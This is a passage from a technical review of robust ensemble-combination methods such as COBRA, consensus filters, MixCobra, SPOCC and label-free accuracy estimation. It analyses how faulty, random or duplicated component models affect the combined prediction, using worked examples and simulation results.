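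An experiment by Has for the random-projection paper supports the same conclusion. It combined 1,000 models of five types, many of them nearly redundant (200 were nearest-neighbour methods that differed only in the number of neighbours). Each simulated problem had between 240 and 320 labelled cases. With that many cases, the theorem's extra term is about 0.99, only slightly below its value for a single case. Yet the kernel filter, without any compression, had a lower average error than the best single model on all five simulated problems. Its error was also lower on two of the four real data sets, and within 2% of the best model's on the other two. On Boston house prices its typical error was 3.04, against 3.57 for the best single model.

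So the guarantee still holds when the models are similar, but combining them may not improve the result. Polikar's condition that ensemble members should make their mistakes on different cases concerns that improvement. The theorem only guarantees that combining them won't make the result worse by more than the extra term.

The theorem also holds when models share errors, but its comparison can then be nearly useless. If all three of the buyer's programs value every house exactly 100 too high, the best of them has a squared error of 10,000, and the theorem guarantees only that the filter's squared error is at most slightly more than that. The stronger form of Proposition 2.1 is much more informative here because it compares the filter with every function of the programs' outputs. One such function subtracts 100 from program A's valuation and has no error, so the filter's error goes to zero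 as labelled cases accumulate, even if nobody has noticed the bias.

More labelled cases can't correct the flood-plain error, though, because all three programs miss the same fact and their outputs contain no trace of it. The average squared error for houses on the flood plain stays at 2,500 or more however many labelled cases there are. A shared error can be corrected if the outputs still differ between cases with different answers.

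### An average is not a guarantee for each query

The bound is on the average error over queries, which can be low even if the answer to one query is terrible. Suppose the filter is off by 5 on ordinary houses and by 400 on thatched ones, which make up one house in 2,000. The mean squared error is about 105, so the root mean squared error is about 10. A buyer who judged the filter by that figure would not know about the large errors on thatched houses.

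The average also runs over samples of data, so an unlucky set of labelled cases could make the filter much worse than the bound. For their version of the filter, which also uses the distance between inputs, Fischer and Mougeot proved that with enough data, the chance of drawing a sample whose average error exceeds any given level falls exponentially with the sample size. Their version doesn't need a good component model, because given enough data, the inputs alone suffice. But its conditions again depend on the number of input variables, and the error is still an average over queries.

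Neighbouring theory does offer guarantees for individual queries. Kpotufe's bound for nearest-neighbour averaging holds at every query at once with high probability. It is tight where many cases lie nearby and weak where there are few, so it would be weakest for something like the thatched house. A bound of this kind on prediction vectors would only control the distance to $T$, so the owner of the house on the flood plain would still be told 300.

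### How COBRA did in simulations

Biau and colleagues also used the eight simulated problems from the Super Learner comparison to test COBRA against its own component models, the five defaults in their software. The problems had 500 to 800 records and 20 to 300 input variables, most of which usually had no effect on the answer. The correlated and uncorrelated versions differ in whether the input variables are correlated, so these tests don't compare similar component models with dissimilar ones. Biau and colleagues usually used 80% of the records for training, split equally between the models and the filter.

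Averaged over 100 runs, COBRA had a lower squared error than all five component models in 12 of the 16 settings. Some of the results:

| Problem | Inputs | Best single model | Its error | COBRA's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | uncorrelated | tree | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| 2 | uncorrelated | random forest | 0.137 | 0.165 |
| 4 | correlated | tree | 9.68 | 9.69 |
| 5 | correlated | tree | 3.15 | 2.17 |
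| 7 | correlated | random forest | 2.73 | 2.91 |
| 8 | uncorrelated | random forest | 0.124 | 0.102 |

The largest proportional gain was on problem 5 with correlated inputs, where the filter's error was 31% below the best single model's. The formula for that problem mixes sudden jumps with smooth curves, so different models may have captured different parts of it. The worst loss was on problem 2 with uncorrelated inputs, where the random forest alone would have been clearly better. The theorem allows such losses, since the filter's error may exceed the best model's by the extra term.

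With five models and the 320 labelled cases of problem 1, however, that term is about 0.19 before constants, roughly seven times COBRA's entire error on that problem. The theorem therefore guarantees very little at these sample sizes, and the good results must come from conditions more favourable than the worst case.

In later work, Has reran the first five problems in both designs. COBRA beat the best single model in seven of the ten settings and lost in the same three it had lost in the original paper (problem 2 in both designs and problem 4 with correlated inputs), so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance in the random draws.

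COBRA and Super Learner each did better in half of their comparisons, but the spread between COBRA's runs is more worrying than its averages. On problem 2 with uncorrelated inputs, COBRA's mean error was 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.88, while Super Learner's was 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Errors can't be negative, so a standard deviation more than twice the mean implies that a few of the hundred runs went very badly. Super Learner had the advantage of training its models on all the training data, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a difference.

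Biau and colleagues also tried three problems with 500 records and 1,000 or 1,500 input variables, where a rate that does not depend on the number of inputs should help most. COBRA beat all the component models on each of them. Its error was 1.00 against 1.50 for the best single model on one problem, and 2.71 against 4.87 on another. But in a separate comparison on the second of these problems, COBRA's mean error was 12.4, against 9.5 for exponential weights. Biau and colleagues do not explain why COBRA's two error figures for the same problem differ so much.

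The original filter has performed less well on real data. On all five real data sets that Has used, COBRA's typical error was slightly higher than the best component model's, by 0.1% for wind-turbine output and by 9% for Seattle house prices.

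## What one faulty model does to the filter

A badly wrong model may have no effect on the unanimous filter, or it may leave the filter with no cases to average. The effect depends most on whether the model makes the same errors on the labelled cases as on the query, and less than one might expect on the size of those errors.

### Faults that cancel out

The filter uses a model's outputs only to find past cases where the model gave a similar output to the one it gives for the query. Suppose program C breaks and values every house at 250. Its valuation of the query then equals its valuation of every past house, so every house counts as close for C. The filter keeps houses 1 to 4, which are close for both A and B, and returns 308, the same answer it would give without C.

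A steady bias cancels too, because it shifts the query and the past houses equally. Inverted output is just as harmless. If C returned 700 minus its usual valuation, cheap houses would get high values, but two houses whose valuations were 6 apart would still be 6 apart. Likewise, a two-class classifier that is always wrong is as useful to the filter as one that is always right, because it sorts the cases into the same two groups.

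The first proposition in the COBRA paper covers all three faults, since the best function of the models' outputs can ignore C, subtract its bias or invert it. Biau and colleagues also give an informal example in which all but one of the models predict well, and say that requiring unanimity will then fail. That claim is too pessimistic for these three faults.

The cancellation depends on scale. If C values every house at ten times its price, its valuations of two houses will be within 10 of each other only if their prices are within about 1, so hardly any house would pass. Rescaling the outputs before comparing them solves this.

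The effect also depends on timing, because the filter compares a fresh output for the query with stored outputs for the labelled cases. Suppose the vendor updates C overnight and the new version adds 100 to every valuation. C now values the query at 510, while the highest stored valuation is 418, so no house passes. The buyer can fix this by running the new version on the old records, but only after noticing that the program has changed.

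### Random output

Suppose that the outputs run from 0 to 1 and that one model returns a uniformly random number regardless of the input. A labelled case passes that model's test only if the number returned for the case falls within ε of the number returned for the query. The chance is about 2ε (slightly less on average, because the query's number may be near 0 or 1). With ε at 0.05, the random model removes about nine in ten of the cases that the other models would have kept.

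The surviving cases are a random sample of the good cases, so the filter's answer gains no new bias. But an average of 20 labels is about three times as noisy as an average of 200. If the good models had found only 10 cases, there would be a 35% chance that none survived. With two independent random models, about one good case in a hundred survives.

Raising ε brings excluded cases back but also loosens the test for the good models, since all the models share a threshold. Fischer and Mougeot suggest, as future work, a separate bandwidth for each model. Giving the random model a very wide bandwidth would in effect remove it.

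Random classifiers do less damage. A classifier that guesses at random between two classes gives a past case the same label as the query half the time, so it removes only half the cases. Mojirsheibani and Pouliot ran a simulation with six classifiers and two equally common classes. One of the six, a linear method unsuited to the data, erred on about 49% of test cases. With 300 records, about a third of them set aside as labelled cases, the unanimous filter erred on 16.2% of test cases, compared with 20.8% for the best single classifier and 24.6% for a majority vote. Their own rule, which uses the past cases with the most similar patterns, erred on 14.9%.

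When one model is excellent, weaker models can still make the filter less accurate than that model alone. In a simulation by Cholaquidis and colleagues with 400 records, a random forest misclassified 0.4% of test cases, and four other classifiers misclassified between 2.0% and 4.9%. The unanimous filter, with 100 of the records as labelled cases, misclassified 1.2%, which was better than the four weaker classifiers but three times the forest's error rate.

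### A fault on the query alone

Things are different when a model works well on nearly all the labelled cases and then fails on the query. In the six-case example, the models' outputs for the query were 5.0, 5.2 and 5.1. Suppose model 3 misfires and returns 9.0 instead. With ε still at 0.5, the comparison becomes:

| Case | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Label | Models that find it close to (5.0, 5.2, 9.0) |
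| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 2 |
| B | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 2 |
| C | 5.1 | 4.9 | 8.8 | 4.9 | 3 |
| D | 9.1 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 1 |
| E | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 |
| F | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0 |

Requiring unanimity keeps only case C and gives a sensible prediction of 4.9. This works because model 3 had already made the same mistake on case C, so the records include an outcome for the pattern "about 5, about 5, about 9". Without case C in the records, no case would pass the filter, and the 0/0 convention would make the prediction 0.

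Other rules respond to the same fault in very different ways:

| Rule | Prediction | Prediction if case C is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus filter, α = 1 | 4.90 | none |
| Consensus filter, α = 2/3 | 5.10 | 5.20 |
| Consensus filter, α = 1/3 | 6.08 | 6.47 |
| KernelCobra, λ = 1 | 4.93 | 5.43 |
| Gaussian kernel on the whole vector, width 0.5 | 4.90 | 7.10 |
| Average of the outputs | 6.40 | 6.40 |
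| Median of the outputs | 5.20 | 5.20 |

The median does well without any labelled cases, since two of the three models are right. The Gaussian kernel does badly when case C is missing, because it squares the distances. Case B is very close to the query for models 1 and 2 but 3.8 away for model 3, so its squared distances add up to 14.6. Case E is about 2 away for every model, which gives a total of only 11.6. Nearly all the weight therefore goes to case E, a compromise between the good models and the faulty one that isn't close to the query for any of them. KernelCobra adds up plain distances, which come to 4.4 for B and 5.9 for E, so it stays closer to the right answer.

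With the yes/no test under unanimity, a single good model is enough to prevent a badly wrong answer, as long as the user treats an empty result as "no answer" and not as zero. The Gaussian kernel lacks this safety property. Suppose model 1 is never more than δ away from the true answer. Any case that passes has a model 1 output within ε of the query's, so its label is at most 2δ + ε away from the query's true answer, and so is the average of such labels. The other models can only remove cases, however wrong they are.

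### Letting one model dissent

Lowering the agreement share α keeps the filter working when one model fails, but some of this protection goes. Suppose the filter requires $k$ of the $M$ models to find a case close, and $f$ models are faulty. The faulty models can't block a case that all the good models accept if $f \le M - k$. They can't push through a case that all the good models reject if $f \le k - 1$. For five models, this gives:

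| Models that must agree | Most faulty models that can't block a good case | Most faulty models that can't push through a bad case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |

If one of three or more models may be faulty, requiring all but one to agree is safe, because the faulty model can neither block a case nor bring one in by itself. With two models, no setting is safe. If both must agree, the faulty one can block every case, and if one is enough, it can bring in cases on its own. The second problem is also why α = 1/3 gave such a poor answer above, where model 3 alone brought in case D.

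In a preprint on two-class problems, Cholaquidis, Fraiman and colleagues (2014) proved a theorem that uses the same kind of count. If α is above 1/2 and at least a share α of the component models are consistent (their errors approach the lowest possible level), the filter is consistent too, whatever the remaining models do. The faulty models then make up less than half of the panel, so a case cannot pass the filter on their votes alone.

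In this theorem, the filter's excess error depends on how fast the slowest good model improves and on a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of labelled cases. So fairly few labelled cases can be enough if most of the models are good. The theorem doesn't help someone who has one good model among several bad ones.

### Two bad models that agree

According to a second, stronger theorem in the same preprint, with enough labelled cases the filter errs no more often than the best component model, even if all the others are bad. The theorem is stated for every value of α, but the proof works only for unanimity.

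The proof groups cases by pattern, the list of labels the classifiers output. With enough labelled cases, the unanimous filter returns the more common true class for each pattern, so it errs only on cases from the less common class. Any single classifier gives the same answer for every case with a given pattern, so it errs on one class or the other and can't do better than the filter. Adding up the errors over all patterns proves the result.

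The proof describes the filter's answer for a pattern using only the labelled cases with exactly that pattern. But when α is below 1, the filter also counts cases whose patterns differ in one or more places, and these can outnumber the exact matches.

A small example shows that this breaks the theorem. Suppose 60% of cases belong to class 1 and 40% to class 0. Model 1 is always right. Models 2 and 3 are coin flips that have nothing to do with the true class, but they give the same result 99% of the time. (The 1% of mismatches makes every pattern possible, which satisfies the theorem's only condition, that the two classes are never equally likely within a pattern.) A query from class 0 arrives, and all three models output 0. Out of 1,000 labelled cases, the filter would on average find:

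| Pattern of the labelled case | Number of cases | True class | Unanimity | α = 2/3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | 198 | 0 | kept | kept |
| 1, 0, 0 | 297 | 1 | dropped | kept |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | dropped | kept |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | dropped | kept |
| all others | 501 | mixed | dropped | dropped |

Under unanimity, all the kept cases belong to class 0, and the filter is right. At α = 2/3, 297 of the 499 kept cases belong to class 1, so the filter returns class 1 even though the perfect model predicted 0. The same error occurs on every class 0 query where the two coins match, because allowing one model to disagree lets the two bad models outvote the good one. The relaxed filter is therefore wrong on 39.6% of all queries, while the best component model is never wrong and the unanimous filter almost never is. A plain majority vote is wrong on 49.5%.

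The damage comes from the correlation between the two bad models. If the coins were independent, the relaxed filter would keep about 300 cases of class 0 and 150 of class 1 for this query, and it would be right. In this example, the filter starts to fail once the coins match more than 80% of the time. Anyone who relaxes unanimity therefore needs to know how often real AI models make the same mistakes.

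Rare classes are especially vulnerable. If class 1 made up 90% of cases, even independent coins would make the relaxed filter fail. For a class 0 query, it would keep about 75 cases of class 0 and 225 of class 1, so it would never return class 0. If class 0 were a rare danger, the filter would miss every instance, even with one perfect detector among its models.

In the later version (2016), Cholaquidis and colleagues state the second theorem only for unanimity and add a rate: the filter's error exceeds the best component model's by at most a term of order $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the number of labelled cases. Tolerance is useful because labelled cases are limited. If they were unlimited, the two theorems together imply that the strict rule would need only one good model, whereas the tolerant rule would need most of the models to be good.

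Choosing α by testing values on held-out cases would avoid the problem in the coin example, since the measured error would be near 40% for α = 2/3 and near zero for unanimity. Cholaquidis and colleagues leave the conditions under which this tuning is valid as an open problem. They used it to distinguish women with ovarian cancer from healthy women by their blood proteins. With five classifiers and just over 30 labelled cases, the tuning led them to require agreement from only three classifiers, and the filter was right about 95% of the time.

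The simulations give little guidance on when to relax the unanimity rule. On one problem in the published version, with 30 labelled cases, unanimity did much worse than the three-out-of-five rule. In the preprint, which used the same problem with only 10 labelled cases, unanimity did better, with an error of 6.0% compared with 7.9% for three out of five. A shortage of labelled cases therefore can't fully explain unanimity's poor result in the published version.

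Mojirsheibani and Pouliot's nearest-pattern rule tolerates disagreement but avoids this problem, because it uses imperfect matches only when exact ones run out. Suppose it uses the nearest 100 cases in the coin example. The query (0, 0, 0) has 198 exact matches, so all 100 come from class 0. The query (0, 0, 1) has two exact matches, so the rule takes the other 98 cases from patterns that differ in one position. Of the cases with those patterns, about 396 belong to class 0 and 3 to class 1, so the rule again gives the right answer.

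Some experimental evidence supports the claim that unanimity resists bad models that agree with each other. In one of Fischer and Mougeot's simulations, the two classes formed concentric circles, which no straight line can separate. Two of the component models were linear classifiers, and both erred on about 52% of test cases. They probably made mostly the same mistakes, because the two methods tend to draw similar lines. The unanimous filter still erred on only 1.1% of test cases, because other models in the panel were nearly perfect.

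### Adding the distance between inputs

Fischer and Mougeot took a different approach to the weak model. Their method, MixCobra, keeps all the models but also checks whether the past case itself resembles the query. Its prediction is

$$T(x) = \frac{\sum_i Y_i\,K\left(\frac{X_i - x}{a}, \frac{\mathbf{r}(X_i) - \mathbf{r}(x)}{b}\right)}{\sum_j K\left(\frac{X_j - x}{a}, \frac{\mathbf{r}(X_j) - \mathbf{r}(x)}{b}\right)}$$

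where $a$ is the bandwidth for the inputs, $b$ is the bandwidth for the outputs, and the other symbols mean the same as in the kernel filters. (The paper calls the bandwidths α and β, but neither is an agreement share.) With a Gaussian kernel, the weight of a labelled case is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\|X_i - x\|^2}{a^2} + \frac{\|\mathbf{r}(X_i) - \mathbf{r}(x)\|^2}{b^2}\right]\right)$$

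If $b$ is very large, the outputs hardly matter and the method averages over cases with similar inputs. If $a$ is very large, the inputs hardly matter and the method becomes a kernel version of COBRA. In the example of the misfiring model, the input term could keep the Gaussian kernel from selecting case E, as long as E's inputs are unlike the query's and the inputs of A and B are similar to the query's. But $b$ applies to all the models, so raising it to reduce a faulty model's influence also reduces the influence of the good ones.

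The inputs can also supply information that is missing from every model's predictions. For example, if the records include each house's location, MixCobra could distinguish the houses on the flood plain from the others. This is why Fischer and Mougeot could prove that MixCobra is consistent even if none of its component models is.

The proof requires $a$ to shrink towards zero while $n a^d b^p$ grows without limit, where $n$ is the number of labelled cases, $d$ the number of inputs and $p$ the number of models. The product is a rough count of the cases left to average, and each extra input or model makes it smaller. Suppose all the inputs and outputs run from 0 to 1, both bandwidths are 0.5, and there are 6 inputs and 8 models. Then 1,000 labelled cases give a product of about 0.06. This figure is pessimistic because the outputs of reasonable models lie close together. The theorem also allows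 $b$ to stay large, and with $b$ at 1 the product is about 16.

Fischer and Mougeot tested MixCobra on the air-compressor and wind-turbine data on which tuning the agreement share had helped the original filter. The mean squared errors were:

| Data | Filter, all models required | Filter, tuned α | MixCobra | Best single model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air compressor | 0.216 | 0.148 | 0.109 | 0.108 |
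| Turbine 1 | 0.188 | 0.142 | 0.090 | 0.091 |
| Turbine 2 | 0.296 | 0.178 | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| Turbine 3 | 0.318 | 0.174 | 0.100 | 0.096 |
| Turbine 4 | 0.240 | 0.164 | 0.095 | 0.094 |
| Turbine 5 | 0.247 | 0.177 | 0.104 | 0.098 |
| Turbine 6 | 0.239 | 0.153 | 0.106 | 0.102 |

On all six turbines, the unanimous filter did worse than each of its eight component models. Missing answers may explain part of this. The data had a mean of zero and a variance of one, so returning 0 gives a squared error of about 1 on a typical query. If the filter found no cases for a tenth of the queries, that alone would add about 0.1 to its error.

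MixCobra came within 7% of the best single model on every data set and beat it on turbine 1. Its error also varied much less across repeated runs on the turbines, with a standard deviation of 0.006 to 0.014, compared with 0.045 to 0.109 for the unanimous filter. The inputs alone can't explain its accuracy, because the nearest-neighbour models relied on the same inputs and had errors of 0.18 to 0.20 on the compressor data.

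None of the eight models in these tests was broken. The weakest, a single decision tree, had an error of 0.264 on the compressor data, about two and a half times that of the best model. The results are therefore evidence about panels of mixed quality, not about how MixCobra performs when a model suddenly fails on one query.

To test how much extra dimensions increase error, Fischer and Mougeot added inputs of pure noise to the six real ones in the compressor data. With 20 noise inputs, MixCobra's error rose from 0.108 to 0.141, while the error of a five-nearest-neighbour model tripled, from 0.188 to 0.566. MixCobra's increase was fairly small, but it became less accurate than plain linear regression, whose error stayed at about 0.118.

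### Copies, coin flips and inverted labels

Albardan, Klein and Colot (2019), in *SPOCC*, proposed three properties that a robust way of combining classifiers should have:

- Random guessing: a classifier that is no more accurate than chance has no effect on the combined answer.
- Adversarial classifiers: a classifier that is less accurate than chance has the same effect as some corrected classifier that is more accurate than chance.
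- Copies: adding an exact copy of a classifier changes nothing.

The consensus filter handles adversarial classifiers well, at least with two classes. Swapping all of a classifier's labels leaves its matches unchanged, so for any value of α, the filter gives the same answer whether the classifier is right 10% or 90% of the time.

Exact copies make no difference under unanimity, as in the earlier example of 20 identical programs. When α is below 1, each copy counts as an extra vote. The query (5.0, 5.2, 9.0) shows what can happen when the panel contains several copies of the faulty model 3:

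| Copies of model 3 in the panel | Cases kept at α = 2/3 | Prediction at α = 2/3 | Prediction under unanimity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B, C | 5.10 | 4.90 |
| 2 | C | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| 3 | C | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| 4 | C, D | 6.95 | 4.90 |

Two or three copies of the faulty model can block cases A and B. Four copies make up two thirds of the panel and can admit case D on their own. If case C were missing, the relaxed filter would then return 9.0, the faulty model's own output.

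Albardan and colleagues note that real ensembles rarely contain exact copies but very often contain classifiers that depend heavily on one another, so a softer version of the property would be better. Unanimity also does well on the softer version, because if two classifiers give the same label on 99% of cases, adding the second removes few of the cases the first accepts. Albardan and colleagues also warn that when most of the classifiers are highly dependent and less accurate than the rest, they tend to lower the whole ensemble's accuracy to their own level. The two matching coins had this effect on the relaxed filter.

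With a limited number of labelled cases, the unanimous filter lacks the first property, which is to ignore a classifier that guesses at random, because a coin flip removes half of the cases. With unlimited cases the coin flip makes no difference, because the two classes keep the same proportions among the cases that remain. But Albardan and colleagues define random guessing by the error rate, and a classifier that is right only half the time can still be useful. Suppose two classifiers output 0 or 1 at random, and the true class is 1 exactly when their outputs match. Each is right half the time, but together they determine the answer. The unanimous filter would get every query right, while a rule with the first property would have to ignore both classifiers. Albardan and colleagues say that any rule that reaches the lowest possible error will have all three properties in the long run. The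 example shows that this holds only if random guessing means output that carries no information, even in combination with the other classifiers.

Their own method, SPOCC, needs far fewer labelled cases than the filter. It records how often each classifier's outputs go with each true class and converts these frequencies into plausibility scores for the classes. It then multiplies the scores of independent classifiers, but for near-copies it takes the lowest score, so that they count only once. A fuller version also reduces the influence of classifiers with high error rates. With 10 classes and 5 classifiers, SPOCC has to estimate about 500 numbers, while the unanimous filter relies on a table of every pattern, which has about a million. SPOCC needs fewer because it models each classifier's relation to the truth separately. For the same reason, it could do no better than chance in the example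 of the two classifiers whose matches reveal the answer.

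## Finding the faulty model from agreement and disagreement

With labelled cases, it's easy to find a generally bad model by comparing each model's outputs with the known answers. Neither the consensus filter's prediction nor a low tuned agreement share α identifies that model, but anyone who runs the filter already has the outputs and labels, so scoring the models takes almost no extra work.

Models 1 and 2 have mean squared errors of 0.03 and 0.02 on the six labelled cases of the earlier worked example. Model 3's is 2.5, nearly all of it from case C. A model that performs badly on all kinds of cases can be identified with fairly few labels. Suppose one classifier is right 90% of the time and another 70%, and their mistakes are independent. On 100 labelled cases, the gap between their scores will average 20 points, with a standard error of about 5.5, so the worse classifier will almost never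 score higher.

Such a score is an average over past cases, so it doesn't show whether a model is right about the query at hand.

### Leaving out one model at a time

For a single query, the filter's own counts give a clue. Leave out each model in turn, and count the labelled cases that pass without it. If one faulty model is blocking cases that the others accept, the count should jump when that model goes. (This is an illustration of the idea, not a published test.)

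Take the query on which model 3 misfired, with outputs (5.0, 5.2, 9.0). Under unanimity, with ε at 0.5, the counts are:

| Model left out | Cases kept | Cases kept if case C is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1 | 0 |
| model 1 | 1 | 0 |
| model 2 | 1 | 0 |
| model 3 | 3 | 2 |

The count changes only when model 3 is left out. The labels of the three cases then average 5.1, within 0.1 of the outputs of models 1 and 2 but 3.9 below model 3's. That makes a fault in model 3 more likely.

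A jump in the count doesn't prove a fault, though. A model can only exclude cases, so leaving one out never lowers the count, and the count also rises if the model draws a useful distinction that the others miss. In the table of houses, leaving out program C raises the count from 3 to 4 by letting in house 4, while leaving out A or B changes nothing. But house 4 sold for 290, which is 24 less than the average for the other three houses, and only C's valuation set it apart. C's valuations are too high, but C may have detected a real difference in that house.

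The count can also point to the wrong model when two models share a fault. Suppose models 2 and 3 both return 9.0 for the query, and the records lack case C. No case passes with all three models, and still none passes when model 2 or model 3 is left out. Leaving out model 1 lets case D pass, so the count points to model 1, even though it is the only model that works.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

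Often nobody knows the right answers, or finding them out costs too much. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, took up this problem for patient records. They wanted to know how often each observer makes mistakes when the patient's true response isn't available. Their method, which they called "slow but sure", alternates between guessing the answers and estimating the error rates:

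1. Guess the true answers, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each observer's error rates as if the guesses were right.
3. Guess the answers again, giving more weight to observers with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) point out in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that this procedure can settle on a poor solution if the first guess is bad. They propose a more direct method for yes/no questions, which ranks the models by how often they agree with one another. Both methods assume that errors are independent given the truth, meaning that among cases with the same true answer, knowing that one model was wrong gives no information about whether another was.

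Under that assumption, agreement reveals accuracy. Let $v_1$ be the share of cases that model 1 gets right minus the share it gets wrong, so that $v_1$ is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a coin flip. Two models agree on a yes/no question when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree works out to $v_1 v_2$. With the answers written as +1 and −1, and with yes and no equally common, this difference is also the covariance of the two models' answers, $Q_{12}$. Three models give three equations:

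$$Q_{12} = v_1 v_2, \qquad Q_{13} = v_1 v_3, \qquad Q_{23} = v_2 v_3$$

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only $v_1$:

$$\frac{Q_{12}\,Q_{13}}{Q_{23}} = \frac{v_1 v_2 \cdot v_1 v_3}{v_2 v_3} = v_1^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v_1 = \sqrt{\frac{Q_{12}\,Q_{13}}{Q_{23}}}$$

Model 1's accuracy is then $(1 + v_1)/2$. Everything on the right-hand side comes from the models' answers, without a single label. Suppose the answers to a large number of questions show this pattern:

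| Pair | Agree on | Covariance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

For model 1 the formula gives $\sqrt{0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24} = 0.8$, which means an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for model 2 and 70% for model 3. If yes and no aren't equally common, all the covariances shrink by the same factor. The models can still be ranked, but the ranking is then by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on the true yes cases and on the true no cases.

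The square root could also be negative. Models that are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree exactly as often as models that are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) likewise found that three classifiers with independent errors always leave two possible solutions, which are mirror images. Choosing between them requires a further assumption, such as that most of the models do better than chance.

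With more than three models, Parisi and colleagues fit one list of $v$ values to all the covariances at once. They take the list from the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which is why they call the method spectral. The entries rank the models and also serve as weights in a vote. In a simulation with 100 classifiers, some of them worse than chance, and 600 unlabelled cases, the top-ranked classifier was truly the best at least 80% of the time, and the best was in the top five more than 99% of the time. Even with labels for all 600 cases, a user would sometimes have picked the wrong classifier.

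### When two of the models are copies

Now let A and B be copies of one model that is right 70% of the time, and let C be an independent model that is right 90% of the time. A and B always agree, so their covariance is 1. Each agrees with C on 66% of cases, which gives a covariance of 0.32. The formula then returns:

| Model | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 100% |
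| B | 70% | 100% |
| C | 90% | 66% |

Someone who used these estimates to find the faulty model would remove the best model. A vote weighted by these estimates would also always follow A and B, so it would be right only 70% of the time.

Dawid and Skene's procedure does no better here. The first majority vote always matches A and B, so step 2 gives them an accuracy of 100%. Step 3 then returns the same answers, and the procedure stops. More unlabelled cases wouldn't help, because the data would be exactly the same if A and B were always right and C were right 66% of the time. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues note that the equations for independent errors sometimes yield impossible accuracies, such as complex numbers, which would show that the assumption is false, but in this example every estimate is a possible accuracy.

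The copies needn't be exact. If A and B agree on 95% of cases, their covariance is 0.9, and the formula still gives an accuracy of 97% for A and B and 67% for C.

Parisi and colleagues considered a related threat, a "cartel" of classifiers that all aim at the same target other than the truth. If that target is unrelated to the truth, their method ignores the cartel as long as the other classifiers have more total weight. A classifier's weight is its $v$ squared, and for cartel members, $v$ measures how well they match the cartel's target. In simulations with 100 classifiers, including a cartel of 20, the method was nearly perfect, while a majority vote was far from perfect.

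But even a small cartel can control the ranking if its members agree closely. A classifier that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.04, while a cartel member that matches the cartel's target 95% of the time has a weight of 0.81. Four such members would outweigh 67 of the 60% classifiers, and the method would then rank classifiers by how well they matched the cartel's target. AI models with a shared bias could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

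On real data, the results depended on how close the classifiers' errors were to being independent. Parisi and colleagues ran 33 standard learning algorithms on 17 data sets. The covariances fitted the theory well on several sets, but on others many classifiers made identical errors, typically because some cases were tightly clustered and others isolated. Even on those sets, the spectral estimate was at least as good a starting point for Dawid and Skene's procedure as a majority vote was.

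### Looking for groups of dependent models

Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015) tried to fix the method for ensembles like this in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*. In their model, each classifier gets its information about the truth through one of several hidden sources. Classifiers that share a source can make many of the same mistakes, while those with different sources make independent errors. In the example, A and B would share a source and C would have its own.

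To find the groups, Jaffe and colleagues compare products of covariances. If four models $i$, $j$, $k$ and $l$ all have independent errors, then $Q_{ij}Q_{kl}$ and $Q_{il}Q_{kj}$ are equal, because both are the product of the same four $v$ values. For each pair of models, they add up the departures from this rule:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k,l \neq i,j} \left| Q_{ij}Q_{kl} - Q_{il}Q_{kj} \right|$$

A high score suggests that $i$ and $j$ share a source. The test needs at least four models, so the owner of A, B and C can't use it.

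If we add an independent model D that is right 80% of the time, the product for the pairs A–B and C–D is 0.48, while the other two pairings each give 0.08, so the errors can't all be independent. But A–B and C–D both score 0.81, so we can't tell from the scores which pair is dependent. With a fifth independent model, E, that is right 75% of the time, A–B scores 1.98 and the next highest pair scores 0.81.

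Once the groups are known, the method estimates what each hidden source would have answered and then treats the sources as independent classifiers. This second stage needs at least three sources, for the same reason the original formula needs three models. The proof that the score separates dependent pairs from independent ones covers only the case where the two classes are equally common and the groups are all the same size. The proof's lower bound for dependent pairs is above zero only when there are more than three groups.

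Even a correct grouping can be interpreted in more than one way. In the example with five models, the outputs would look the same if A and B were always right and C, D and E shared a flawed source. C would then be right 66% of the time, D 62% and E 60%. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge that their model isn't unique and that classifiers with independent errors can also be described as a single group whose hidden source is the truth. So the user has to judge which interpretation is more plausible, or get some labels. In the example, ten randomly chosen labelled cases would include at least one mistake by A about 97% of the time, and one mistake is enough to rule out the interpretation in which A is always right.

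Jaffe and colleagues tested the method on data from a competition to detect cancer mutations in DNA, in which laboratories around the world had supplied more than 100 classifiers. The table gives the balanced error (the average of the error rates on the two classes) in per cent:

| Data set | Best single classifier | Majority vote | Independence assumed | Independence assumed, true accuracies supplied | Groups allowed |
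| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S1 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| S2 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| S3 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

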